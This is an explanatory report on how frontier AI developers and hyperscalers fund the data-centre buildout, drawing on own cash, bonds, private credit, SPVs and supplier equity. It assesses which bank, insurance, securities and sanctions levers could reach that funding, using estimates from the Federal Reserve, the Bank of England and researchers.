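# Which AI developers financial levers can and cannot reach

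## How AI developers raise money and what a financial lever is

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are leading American examples, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a Chinese one. Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity, and developers have to pay for most of this before customers pay them. Much of the money comes from outside the company, and some of that passes through regulated finance, meaning banks, insurers, pension funds, public securities markets and other financiers that work under a supervisor or binding rules.

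A financial lever is a rule or decision that changes the price, amount or conditions of a developer's funding. Regulators, lenders and investors can all use one. Whether it has any effect depends on its contact points, which are the places where the developer's funding passes through regulated finance, and on how easily the developer can raise the same money elsewhere.

### Where a dollar goes

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) put the cost of a representative training campus at roughly $8.2 billion. The campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. About $5.6 billion (68%) buys computing equipment, including some 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips. The building costs $2.2 billion (27%) and extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion (5%). Most of the money therefore buys machines that age in years rather than decades,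 which matters to anyone who lends against them.

The shortest route for that dollar runs from an advertiser to Alphabet, Google's parent, which pays chip suppliers and builders out of its profits, without a lender. Alphabet's shares trade on a public exchange, so it owes investors regular disclosures, but no bank or insurer has to approve these purchases.

A longer route might start with a retiree who buys an annuity. The life insurer puts part of the premium into a private credit fund, which makes loans that do not trade on public markets. The fund lends to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to own one campus and borrow against it. The SPV pays the contractors. A large cloud company leases the campus, and an AI lab rents computing power from the cloud company. Repayment runs from the lab back through the cloud company, the SPV and the fund to the insurer. The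 Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes the middle of this chain, where lease payments service the SPV's debt, private credit funds and other institutions hold that debt, and banks supply the vehicles with funding lines. One campus can have several such chains because a developer may finance the property, the construction and the equipment separately, as Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) notes.

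International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) notes that when a data center is financed through a separate vehicle, the company whose name is on the project may not be the one that owes the debt. A limit on bank loans to Meta would not cover a loan to a company that rents a building to Meta, unless the limit also counted leases and guarantees.

Labs with short credit histories similarly use other companies' credit. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* that institutional investors lend the money up front for Anthropic's order of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, while Google and the chip company Broadcom make Anthropic's future payments more dependable. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing as long as established suppliers stay willing to carry part of the risk. The supplier's willingness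 therefore matters nearly as much to a financial lever as the lender's.

Some AI developers also raise money from their suppliers. Large cloud companies and chip designers hold more than $100 billion of equity in model developers and cloud start-ups, which spend the money on their investors' chips and computing. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described this arrangement in a November speech summarised in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He added that the stakes are small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the recipients. Bank supervisors have no authority over a chip company that buys shares in its own customer.

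### The payers

Hyperscalers are the few companies running cloud data centers at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They fund their spending from operating profits first and borrow the remainder, and the amount they borrow is growing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Alphabet and Meta train frontier models themselves. All five also support other developers' models by renting out computing capacity, holding shares or providing guarantees.

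Independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models. They spend more than they earn and cover the difference by selling shares to venture funds, suppliers and sovereign wealth funds, and by signing long contracts for computing capacity that other companies borrow money to build.

Neoclouds are younger, smaller cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known. They borrow heavily to buy the chips and pledge the hardware and their customers' contracts as security. Of all the payers, they are probably the most exposed if lenders become less willing to lend, because they have no search engine or software business to fund them instead.

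Chip designers have become financiers as well as suppliers. Some large designers guarantee the resale value of chips that a smaller firm pledges for a loan, so the lender can rely on the supplier's credit if the borrower fails. They have the money to back these guarantees. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper covered in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), semiconductor producers invested a little over half of their recent operating cash flow and repaid more debt than they issued, while data-center builders invested nearly all of their cash flow.

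Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth. The most important ones for AI developers belong to Gulf governments and include the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX. These funds buy shares in labs and pay for data centers. Their owners usually want each deal to earn a commercial return, but they do not need it to.

Chinese AI developers get money from the profits of large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, from private investors, and from national and local government funds and state-owned banks. Chinese authorities supervise nearly all of this money. American rules affect it only when a Chinese firm wants American investors, American goods or dollar payments.

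### Who supervises whom

American financial supervisors have authority over those who finance AI developers, but only rarely over the developers themselves. For example, the Federal Reserve can tell a bank how much capital to hold against a loan to Oracle, but it cannot tell Oracle how many chips to buy.

| Source of money | Supervisor | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Capital requirements, lending limits, examinations, stress tests |
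| Life insurers | Each state's insurance regulator | Capital charges that rise with an asset's risk, limits on some investments |
| Public shares and bonds, mutual funds | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Disclosure, action against fraud, limits on fund borrowing |
| Company pension plans | Department of Labor, under the pension law ERISA | A duty to invest prudently and in members' interest |
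| State and city pension funds | State legislatures and boards of trustees | Investment policies, bans on particular holdings |
| Private credit, venture and buyout funds | SEC, through the fund's manager | Registration of many managers, confidential reports, action against fraud |
| Dealings with sanctioned parties | The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control | Freezing assets, banning transactions |

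Banks are where financial levers have the most contact with AI funding. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed estimates that the biggest American banks have a combined exposure of nearly $1 trillion to big technology companies, data center builders, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities, and its annual stress test covers those banks. The figure includes exposure to whole classes of borrower, so it overstates what banks have lent for AI alone.

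Private funds face lighter rules because of who invests in them. The Investment Company Act of 1940 protects ordinary savers by requiring mutual funds to publish their holdings, limit their borrowing and keep most of their assets easy to sell. A fund is exempt from the Act if it makes no public offering and either has no more than 100 owners or admits only "qualified purchasers", which include large institutions and people with at least $5 million of investments. The theory is that such investors can look after themselves. Private funds also face lighter rules because they have no insured depositors and usually lock their investors in for years, so a run is much less likely than at a bank. No supervisor sets a capital requirement for a typical private credit fund or caps what it lends to one borrower. In 2023 the SEC tried to make managers send investors standard quarterly statements of fees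 and performance, but a federal appeals court struck down the rules in 2024.

Private funds, however, get much of their money from life insurers, pension plans and banks, each of which has a supervisor. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on the Fed's November review of financial stability, the riskier slices of data-center debt are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds, many of them open to the public, that lend to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles. Barr has argued that strong bank regulation also curbs risks outside the banks (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). If he is right, a bank rule can affect a private lender through its credit line, but the effect weakens at each step.

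These supervisors can use their powers only for certain purposes, which limits them as much as their reach does. Congress and the states gave them those powers to keep banks and insurers solvent and to protect investors. A bank regulator who wanted to slow AI because the models are dangerous would need either a new law or an argument that the loans endanger the bank. That argument is hard to make at present because the Fed described the banking system as sound in its report, and Barr said direct losses worried him less since the debt behind the boom remains limited. The argument would become easier to make if borrowing kept growing at its current rate.

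### Four kinds of lever

A regulator can make borrowing more expensive, usually by raising capital requirements, which set how much of a loan a bank must fund with its shareholders' money instead of cheaper deposits or debt. Suppose a new rule raises the capital a bank must hold against a $100 loan from $10 to $15, and shareholders expect a return ten percentage points above the bank's cost of borrowing. Funding the extra $5 with capital costs the bank 50 cents more a year, so it has to charge the borrower about half a percentage point more to break even.

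Half a percentage point is a small difference in this market. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* reports that private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan. Data-center builders borrow from private lenders anyway. For an $8.2 billion campus, if it were financed entirely with debt, the difference would be between $123 million and $164 million a year. Some of those borrowers may have had no bank offer, so their choice doesn't prove that they are indifferent to price. The difference still puts a rough limit on the lever, because once a rule adds more than about two points to the price of bank loans, borrowers who can get private credit have a reason to switch. On the same assumptions, the rule would have to triple the bank's capital to add two points.

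Limiting the amount works differently, because a borrower cannot get past a cap by paying more. US law generally stops a national bank from lending one borrower more than 15% of the bank's capital, plus another 10% if that part is secured by collateral that is easy to sell. For a bank with $200 billion of capital, the basic limit is $30 billion, enough for three of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses. Several banks can also share a loan. The existing limit protects each bank from a single borrower's default, so a cap meant to restrain AI would instead have to cover the banks' combined lending to the whole sector.

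Disclosure rules reduce funding only indirectly, when investors read something that makes them charge more or walk away. They also show a regulator where financial levers could reach a developer. Little of this information is available for SPVs, which often sell their debt privately and so publish no prospectus. Barr warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides". Van Nieuwerburgh proposes comparable disclosure of who owns the assets, holds the debt, signs the leases and gives the guarantees, according to Xu Chao (许超) in *史上最大投资潮* ("The largest investment wave in history"), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The proposal is meant to trace risk, not to stop AI investment, but any cap on the amount invested would need much the same data.

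The bluntest lever is a prohibition. When the Treasury's sanctions office puts a company on its list of blocked parties, Americans may not deal with it, and banks must freeze any of its property they hold. Separate Treasury rules, in force since January 2025, bar Americans from some investments in Chinese AI developers. A prohibition cuts off all the money within its scope, so its effect depends on how broad that scope is and whether someone outside it will provide the money instead.

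### Measuring a lever's effect

One calculation puts all these levers on the same scale:

**cut in spending = s × f × (1 − r)**

Here *s* is the channel's share of the developer's spending, *f* is the fraction of that channel the lever removes, and *r* is the replacement rate, the share of the lost funding that the borrower replaces from another source. Suppose a channel supplies 30% of spending, a rule halves the channel's funding, and borrowers replace two thirds of the loss elsewhere. Spending falls by 0.30 × 0.50 × 1/3, or 5%.

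If hyperscalers' spending keeps roughly doubling each year, as it is set to do between 2025 and 2026, a 5% cut would delay its growth by about 27 days. If none of the lost funding were replaced, the cut would be 15% and the delay a little under three months.

Some of these terms are easier to estimate than others. Company accounts and central-bank surveys give a fair idea of *s*, at least for public companies. A prohibition or a cap sets *f* more or less directly, but for a price rise or a disclosure rule, *f* depends on how borrowers and investors react. The replacement rate is the hardest to estimate. It includes the developer's own cash, so a hyperscaler that loses a loan and uses profits instead has a replacement rate of one, and the lever has no effect. The rate also changes over time, since a borrower who cannot replace a bank within a month may well do so within a year. The best evidence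 on it comes from episodes in which regulators restricted bank lending.

The effects of two levers also cannot simply be added together. Suppose two channels each supply 30% of spending, and a borrower who loses money in one replaces a third of the loss from the other and a third from elsewhere. If a regulator halves one channel, spending falls by 5%, as in the example. If the regulator halves both, and neither has any slack to cover for the other, the borrower can replace only a third of the loss. Spending then falls by 20%, twice the sum of the separate effects.

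## How much of the money comes from each source

The effect of a financial lever depends partly on *s*, the share of spending that a channel supplies. That share is hard to estimate because published totals for AI finance in 2026 range from about $450 billion to just over $4 trillion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

Suppose a cloud company borrows $10 billion in 2025 and another $10 billion in 2026. It also signs a 15-year data center lease that starts in 2028 and costs $1 billion a year. Its new borrowing for 2026 is $10 billion, its outstanding debt is $20 billion and its lease commitments are $15 billion. A newspaper could fairly report any of these figures as the company's AI financing, but only the new borrowing measures how much it raised in 2026.

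### The Federal Reserve's figures

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to "advanced computing" by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing rose from less than 6% of the investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) issued by companies outside finance in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. These figures come from the Fed's November 2026 review of financial stability, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*.

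The $680 billion excludes some of the lending that is hardest to observe. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed counted public bond sales and sales under Rule 144A, which allows dealers to resell unregistered securities to large institutions. It did not count placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which borrowers usually negotiate directly with a few investors. Private credit funds often lend this way. The figure also excludes shares and reinvested profits, and some of the new debt may have only replaced old debt.

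The Fed estimates that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, which again excludes most private deals. If none of the 2026 borrowing repaid earlier AI debt, about 60% of this total is less than a year old, so a study of who held AI debt at the end of 2025 would miss most of today's market.

Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started. They have also taken on more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Under a residual value guarantee, the guarantor must cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount when a loan or lease ends.

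Barr described the sum of these obligations as their "potential maximum nominal value". The sum is nominal because the Fed did not discount later payments. Fifteen annual payments of $1 billion add $15 billion to the total, but at a 6% interest rate they are worth about $9.7 billion on the day the lease starts. The sum is a maximum because a guarantor rarely has to pay the whole amount. If Nvidia guaranteed that some chips would sell for $10 billion and they sold for $7 billion, it would owe $3 billion.

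For these reasons the Fed warns against comparing the promises directly with the seven companies' ordinary debt, which is around $800 billion. EconoTimes reports that this debt had passed that level by the middle of 2026, while Barr expected it to do so by the end of the year. The promises still matter because weaker borrowers rely on them for credit. The BIS article *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work much like debt but are mostly off corporate balance sheets.

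### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England published a review thirteen days after the Fed's and put hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That total includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), which notes that it is not a tally of losses. The Fed's figures of $800 billion in debt and $3 trillion in promises add up to a similar amount, $3.8 trillion.

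The match is partly luck, since the two central banks looked at different companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Bank's hyperscalers as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. That list leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom, two of the chip designers in the Fed's seven, and adds a company that in November agreed a $32 billion debt deal for access to chips.

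The Bank also expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of investment-grade companies' bond issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The 8% is compatible with the Fed's 31% because the Fed counted every kind of company borrowing for advanced computing and left financial firms out of the comparison, while the Bank counted only hyperscalers and compared them with a worldwide total.

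The Bank's and the Fed's totals for AI-related debt are harder to reconcile. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank put global issuance at about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for 2025. The Fed's total by October was $230 billion higher. At the average pace in the Fed's figures for the year, roughly $70 billion a month, companies would need more than three months to borrow the difference. The central banks must have defined AI-related debt differently, and the choice of definition changes the total by perhaps a quarter.

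### Stefan Hepp's map of the debt

Central banks' totals show only roughly who lent the money and what will repay it. Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's business school, sorted outstanding AI debt by type in a working paper and summarised the results in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*.

| Type of debt | Amount outstanding | Share of total | What mainly repays it |
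|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion | 49% | The company's profits from all its businesses |
| Project and data-center finance | $250 billion | 23% | Rent from a particular building's tenant |
| Private credit | $200 billion | 19% | Varies by deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | 6% | Income from infrastructure or pooled assets |
| Loans secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | 3% | Customers' contracts, then resale of the chips |

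These add up to about $1.07 trillion. The Fed's total of $1.1 trillion is close, but it doesn't confirm Hepp's, because Hepp included private credit, which the Fed mostly left out.

The $200 billion figure for private credit is the least certain of these numbers. Hepp calls it an estimate rather than an observed total. American private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026), so $200 billion would be roughly a tenth of their assets. That share seems plausible, but so does a much larger one. If the true figure were $400 billion, private credit would supply 32% of the debt instead of 19%, and a rule confined to banks and public markets would miss a correspondingly larger share.

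Hepp left out suppliers' financing and guarantees, on the grounds that nobody can measure them reliably. Hepp also left out leases that have not begun, which the rating agency S&P put at about $675 billion across the hyperscalers. The Fed's figure is higher, probably because it covers more companies and perhaps because it is more recent.

Hepp then tested the map against a severe fall in confidence, in which AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. The share-price fall is an assumption chosen to strain the system, not a forecast. Lenders permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the debt on the map. They lose far less than shareholders because a company can keep paying interest after its share price halves, and a data center with a solvent tenant still collects rent.

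A downturn would affect borrowers at different speeds. A lender whose loan is secured on shares can demand more collateral as soon as the shares fall, while one whose loan is secured on chips has to revalue them first. A project loan may look healthy until the tenant weakens or the loan comes due and nobody will refinance it. Since many of these lenders don't depend on short-term funding and private loans seldom trade, Hepp expects a downturn to unfold over a long period, through delayed projects, weaker fundraising and failed refinancings.

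The more useful result for a regulator is Hepp's finding that the first losses would fall mainly outside the regulated banking system, on private credit funds and specialised AI-infrastructure vehicles. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, a bank lends $70 million with first claim on the assets, and a private credit fund lends the other $30 million with second claim. If the data center later sells for $80 million, the bank is repaid in full and the fund loses $20 million. Losses like these would then pass to the funds' investors, mostly pension plans and endowments, and to insurers owned by private equity firms.

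That further weakens a bank supervisor's case for restricting such loans. State insurance regulators and pension trustees have a better case, because their institutions would take losses before the bank does. They may also have more influence than their share of the money suggests, because the bank might not lend its $70 million if their institutions stopped supplying the fund's $30 million.

Banks' share of the money could shrink further. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors, and the Spanish bank BBVA is considering a deal to pass on the risk of about €500 million of data-center loans, according to Faisal.

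Regulation of AI itself could also tighten credit. Hepp notes that in July 2026 American lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models, and argues that such measures could reduce the expected demand for paid computing. Lenders consider that demand when deciding whether a data center can repay its loans, so an AI safety law might cut funding even if no financial regulator acts.

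### Counting the same dollar twice

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The circular part is easiest to see with invented numbers:

1. A chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab.
2. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud firm for computing capacity.
3. The cloud firm spends $8 billion on the chip maker's chips and $2 billion on buildings and power.

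The press releases add up to $28 billion: a $10 billion investment, a $10 billion computing contract and an $8 billion chip order. But the cloud firm has bought only $10 billion of chips, buildings and power equipment. If it had borrowed the $8 billion for the chips and used the lab's payments to repay the loan, the announcements would total $36 billion, but it would have bought the same things.

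The chip maker's net spending is much less than $10 billion. If the chips cost $2 billion to make, it has paid $12 billion for the shares and the manufacturing and received $8 billion from the cloud firm. It has therefore spent a net $4 billion to acquire $10 billion of shares in the lab, although whether they are worth that much depends on the lab's future.

When a chip maker guarantees a borrower's chips, it or a hyperscaler often owns shares in that borrower too, according to a Federal Reserve review reported by Fan Zhijing in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, "A major report from the Federal Reserve"). The Fed concludes that large technology companies stand to lose far more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

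Although the money is circular, the lab in the example still gets $10 billion of computing, and a rule that stopped the chip maker's investment would take that away. But the chip maker would also lose an $8 billion sale, so it has a strong reason to look for another way to fund its customer, perhaps by guaranteeing a loan from a private credit fund. The replacement rate is therefore likely to be high while demand for chips is strong. It could collapse in a slump, because the chip maker would lose sales, its stake in the lab would lose value, and it would have to honour its guarantees, all at about the same time.

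Double counting also happens without circular deals. Hepp points out that one long-term computing contract can be a backlog of orders for the cloud firm, evidence of future income for its lender and a purchase commitment for its customer. The Fed's totals also overlap. If an SPV sells bonds under Rule 144A to build a data center that Meta leases, the bonds appear in the $680 billion. Until the lease starts, it appears among the $3 trillion of promises, so adding the two totals would count the same building twice.

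### How much goes to frontier training

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure also pays for things that have little to do with frontier models, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud storage. Much of the spending on AI chips goes to answering customers' questions rather than to training and research. Company accounts generally don't separate these uses, and the same chips can switch between them from one week to the next.

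The timing also differs, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus gives a sense of how much. If the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the campus loses about $1.25 billion of its value a year, not counting electricity, staff and interest. Five such campuses, with a combined gigawatt of power, would cost $41 billion to build. A four-month training run that occupied all five would use up about $2 billion of that.

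The lab needs a couple of billion dollars for the training run, but someone has to raise twenty times as much for construction before the run can begin. This is the main reason to think finance could constrain frontier AI. A lever that works on construction affects much more money than one that works on the lab's own budget.

A developer can protect its training, though. Suppose restricted finance leaves it with 5% less computing capacity than planned, and it had intended to use 30% of the planned total for training and research. It could leave that work untouched by cutting everything else by about 7%. It would then have less capacity to sell and less revenue to show its next investors, so it could not do this indefinitely. In the short run, a cut in total spending will probably reduce frontier training by a smaller percentage.

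### Spending in 2026 by source

Forecasts of the financing mix have quickly become outdated. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected data centers to need about $3 trillion by 2028, half of it from hyperscalers' cash flows and $200 billion from corporate debt, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. The five largest hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, and the lowest estimate for 2026 is $228 billion. That would bring their two-year total to at least $348 billion, though not all of it is for data centers.

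An estimate for 2026 should count money when someone spends it on buildings or equipment, and leave out the contracts that later repay it. Hepp expects the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure to be roughly double the $380 billion of 2025, or about $760 billion. Subtracting the money they raise from bonds gives the part they pay from their own cash, assuming all the bond money goes to capital projects. If some of it repays old debt or buys back shares, their own cash covers more.

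The estimates for the remaining sources are rougher. EconoTimes puts AI-related bonds, broadly measured, at $570 billion to $680 billion, and subtracting the hyperscalers' share leaves the bonds of other companies and vehicles. The loan estimate starts from the $485 billion of project finance, private credit and chip-secured debt on Hepp's map. About 60% of the public debt in the Fed's estimate dates from 2026. If 30% to 60% of the loans on Hepp's map do too, lenders supplied $145 billion to $290 billion this year.

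Together these sources come to between $1.2 trillion and $1.5 trillion. That range is probably too high, because some bonds replaced old debt and some project finance takes the form of bonds, so it is counted twice. But the Fed's $680 billion figure only runs through October, which lowers the total.

Equity has no separate amount in this split because labs spend much of it on renting computing power, and that rent becomes part of a cloud company's cash. As a result, the split understates how much OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors. Gulf money overlaps with several of the other sources. The American figures mostly exclude Chinese developers' spending.

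With these shares, the formula gives a first estimate of a lending rule's effect. If a rule halved bank and private credit lending and borrowers replaced two thirds of the lost funding, total spending would fall by 2% to 4%. Hyperscalers' own cash, which no lender controls, is about a third of the total or somewhat more.

| Source | Amount in 2026 | Share of measured total | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
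| Hyperscalers' own cash | $455–530 billion | 32–43% | Capital expenditure of $760 billion minus bonds |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $230–305 billion | 15–26% | Lowest market estimate to the Bank of England's projection, which includes SpaceX |
| Bonds of other companies and vehicles | $265–450 billion | 20–33% | All AI-related bonds minus hyperscalers' bonds |
| Bank project loans and private credit | $145–290 billion | 11–22% | 30–60% of the $485 billion on Hepp's map |
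| Venture and supplier equity | Unknown | Not included | Suppliers' stakes exceed $100 billion but built up over several years |
| Gulf sovereign funds | Unknown | Not included | Overlaps with equity and data-center funding |
| Chinese state and corporate money | Unknown | Not included | Largely outside the American figures |

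## Big technology companies' own cash and their bonds

Like Alphabet, Amazon needs no lender's approval when it buys servers with money from its shops and its cloud business. Its bank only transfers the money to the chip supplier and has no loan it could refuse to renew. For this spending, *f* in the formula is zero, because there is no funding for a financial rule to remove.

Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment spending, for the year to September 2026. That would pay for about twenty of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses. Shareholders can object to the spending, but they have little power where a founder controls the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

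Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all their capital expenditure with their own cash. The financial data company FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt equalled 9% of five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in their 2024 financial years and 32% in the year to mid-2026. They borrow because their free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus cash capital expenditure, has almost disappeared.

### Epoch AI's forecast and the third-quarter results

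Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the combined quarterly figures in the financial filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The data run from the second quarter of 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%. If these trends continue, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

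Capital expenditure therefore grew about 38% a year relative to operating cash flow (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38). Working backwards from the point where the two are equal implies that capital expenditure took only about 35% of operating cash flow in mid-2023, so a rule on hyperscalers' borrowing would have achieved very little then. If both trends last a year beyond that point, capital expenditure will reach 138% of operating cash flow, and the companies will have to get more than a quarter of the money from other sources.

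Epoch describes this as a simple extrapolation rather than a full forecast. Starting the cash-flow trend at an earlier date puts the crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter, partly because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch didn't model how much extra cash the new data centers will earn, and it left out new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but use little cash at signing.

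The third-quarter results are a first test. Yicai compiled free cash flow for four of the companies. The Oracle figure comes from 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) ("Oracle's cloud revenue jumps 62%"). It covers June to August because Oracle's financial year starts in June.

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | −$5.4 billion |
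| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Together the five companies spent about $31 billion more than their operations brought in. Epoch's date for when their combined spending would overtake their cash from operations was therefore about right, or slightly late if an investment note on Advisor Perspectives is correct in dating this to the second quarter. Epoch's dates look too late by about three quarters for Alphabet and about a year for Meta.

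A single quarter can mislead, though. Alphabet's shortfall included a $5.2 billion European Union fine (Yicai) and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Without those two items, Alphabet would have come close to breaking even, and over the past twelve months it had $19.7 billion left after capital expenditure. Microsoft's surplus was partly luck, because suppliers delivered some outside computing capacity late, so the company spent about $5 billion less than planned.

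Amazon's quarterly shortfall of $33.5 billion was more than four times what analysts expected. Its operations generated $42.4 billion, and it spent $75.9 billion, net of items such as equipment sales. Dong Jing (董静), in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场* ("Minus $33.5 billion! The Amazon figure that stunned the market"), points out that these numbers are hard to reconcile with Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion this year. To stay within the plan, Amazon would have to cut spending by 37% in the fourth quarter, even though its chief executive says demand exceeds supply. Either Amazon paid some bills early or it will exceed the plan. The twelve-month figure is a safer guide, and it also shows a shortfall, which grew to $42.4 billion from $7.6 billion three months earlier.

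These results also show the limits of a lever on outside finance. The four companies with shortfalls were short about $50 billion in total, roughly 25% of their capital expenditure that quarter. Even if nobody had bought their bonds or shares and they had not drawn on their savings, they could still have paid for the other 75%, not counting dividends and debt repayments.

That fraction is likely to shrink for a while. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) cites Reuters figures in which the five companies' annual capital expenditure rises by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by $340 billion. Yicai reports that S&P expects free cash flow to recover only by 2029. If S&P is right, a lever on hyperscalers' borrowing could matter most over about the next three years.

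### What a company does when cash runs short

Stopping share buybacks is the easiest way for these companies to free cash, because it needs no one's consent and delays no project. The five hyperscalers spent $50 billion buying their own shares in the last quarter of 2021 and $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Alphabet bought none in the third quarter. The drop freed as much as $45 billion a quarter, and ending the remaining buybacks would free only about $5 billion more.

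They can also draw on savings. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities it can easily sell (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). If free cash flow stayed as negative as it was in the third quarter, that would last almost ten years. But S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to exceed $225 billion in 2027. If operating cash flow held at its third-quarter rate of about $131 billion a year, the savings would cover the gap between the two for ten months, or about fifteen if operating cash flow grew by 23%.

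Most of the new money comes from bonds. Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter and $115.1 billion over nine months, yet its cash still fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion. It borrowed much more than its free cash flow shortfall. Free cash flow leaves out purchases of shares in other companies, including AI labs, so a hyperscaler may borrow for those as well. According to Yicai, S&P counted nearly $300 billion of bonds from the largest cloud companies in the first nine months of 2026 and expects more than $400 billion for the year, so the Bank of England's figure of $305 billion already looks low.

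Big technology companies are selling shares again after a long absence. In June Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale, which FactSet describes as the largest ever by a listed company. Of that, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI spending, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The rest mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, which Alphabet would otherwise have paid in cash. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Shares are a natural replacement for bonds because they never have to be repaid and a company doesn't need a good credit rating to sell them, but selling new ones leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

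Oracle has its customers cover part of its capital spending. In its latest quarter, it signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that require no extra capital from Oracle, because customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, Wallstreetcn reports. It plans $90 billion to $95 billion of capital expenditure for the year, but no more than $70 billion after subtracting customers' contributions.

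Companies seem to delay projects only as a last resort. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported results, its largest one-day fall since going public, and Amazon's and Meta's shares fell too. None of the three cut its spending plan. Amazon still expects to spend $220 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because of the late deliveries. So far investors have made the buildout more expensive for shareholders without slowing it.

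### Where a bond meets regulated finance

To sell a bond, a company normally hires a group of banks as underwriters. The banks agree on a price with the company, buy the bonds and resell them to investors, usually within days. Rating agencies publish an opinion on the risk of default. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds then hold the bonds, often for years. Regulators have some authority at every stage, but less than you might expect given how many of these institutions they supervise.

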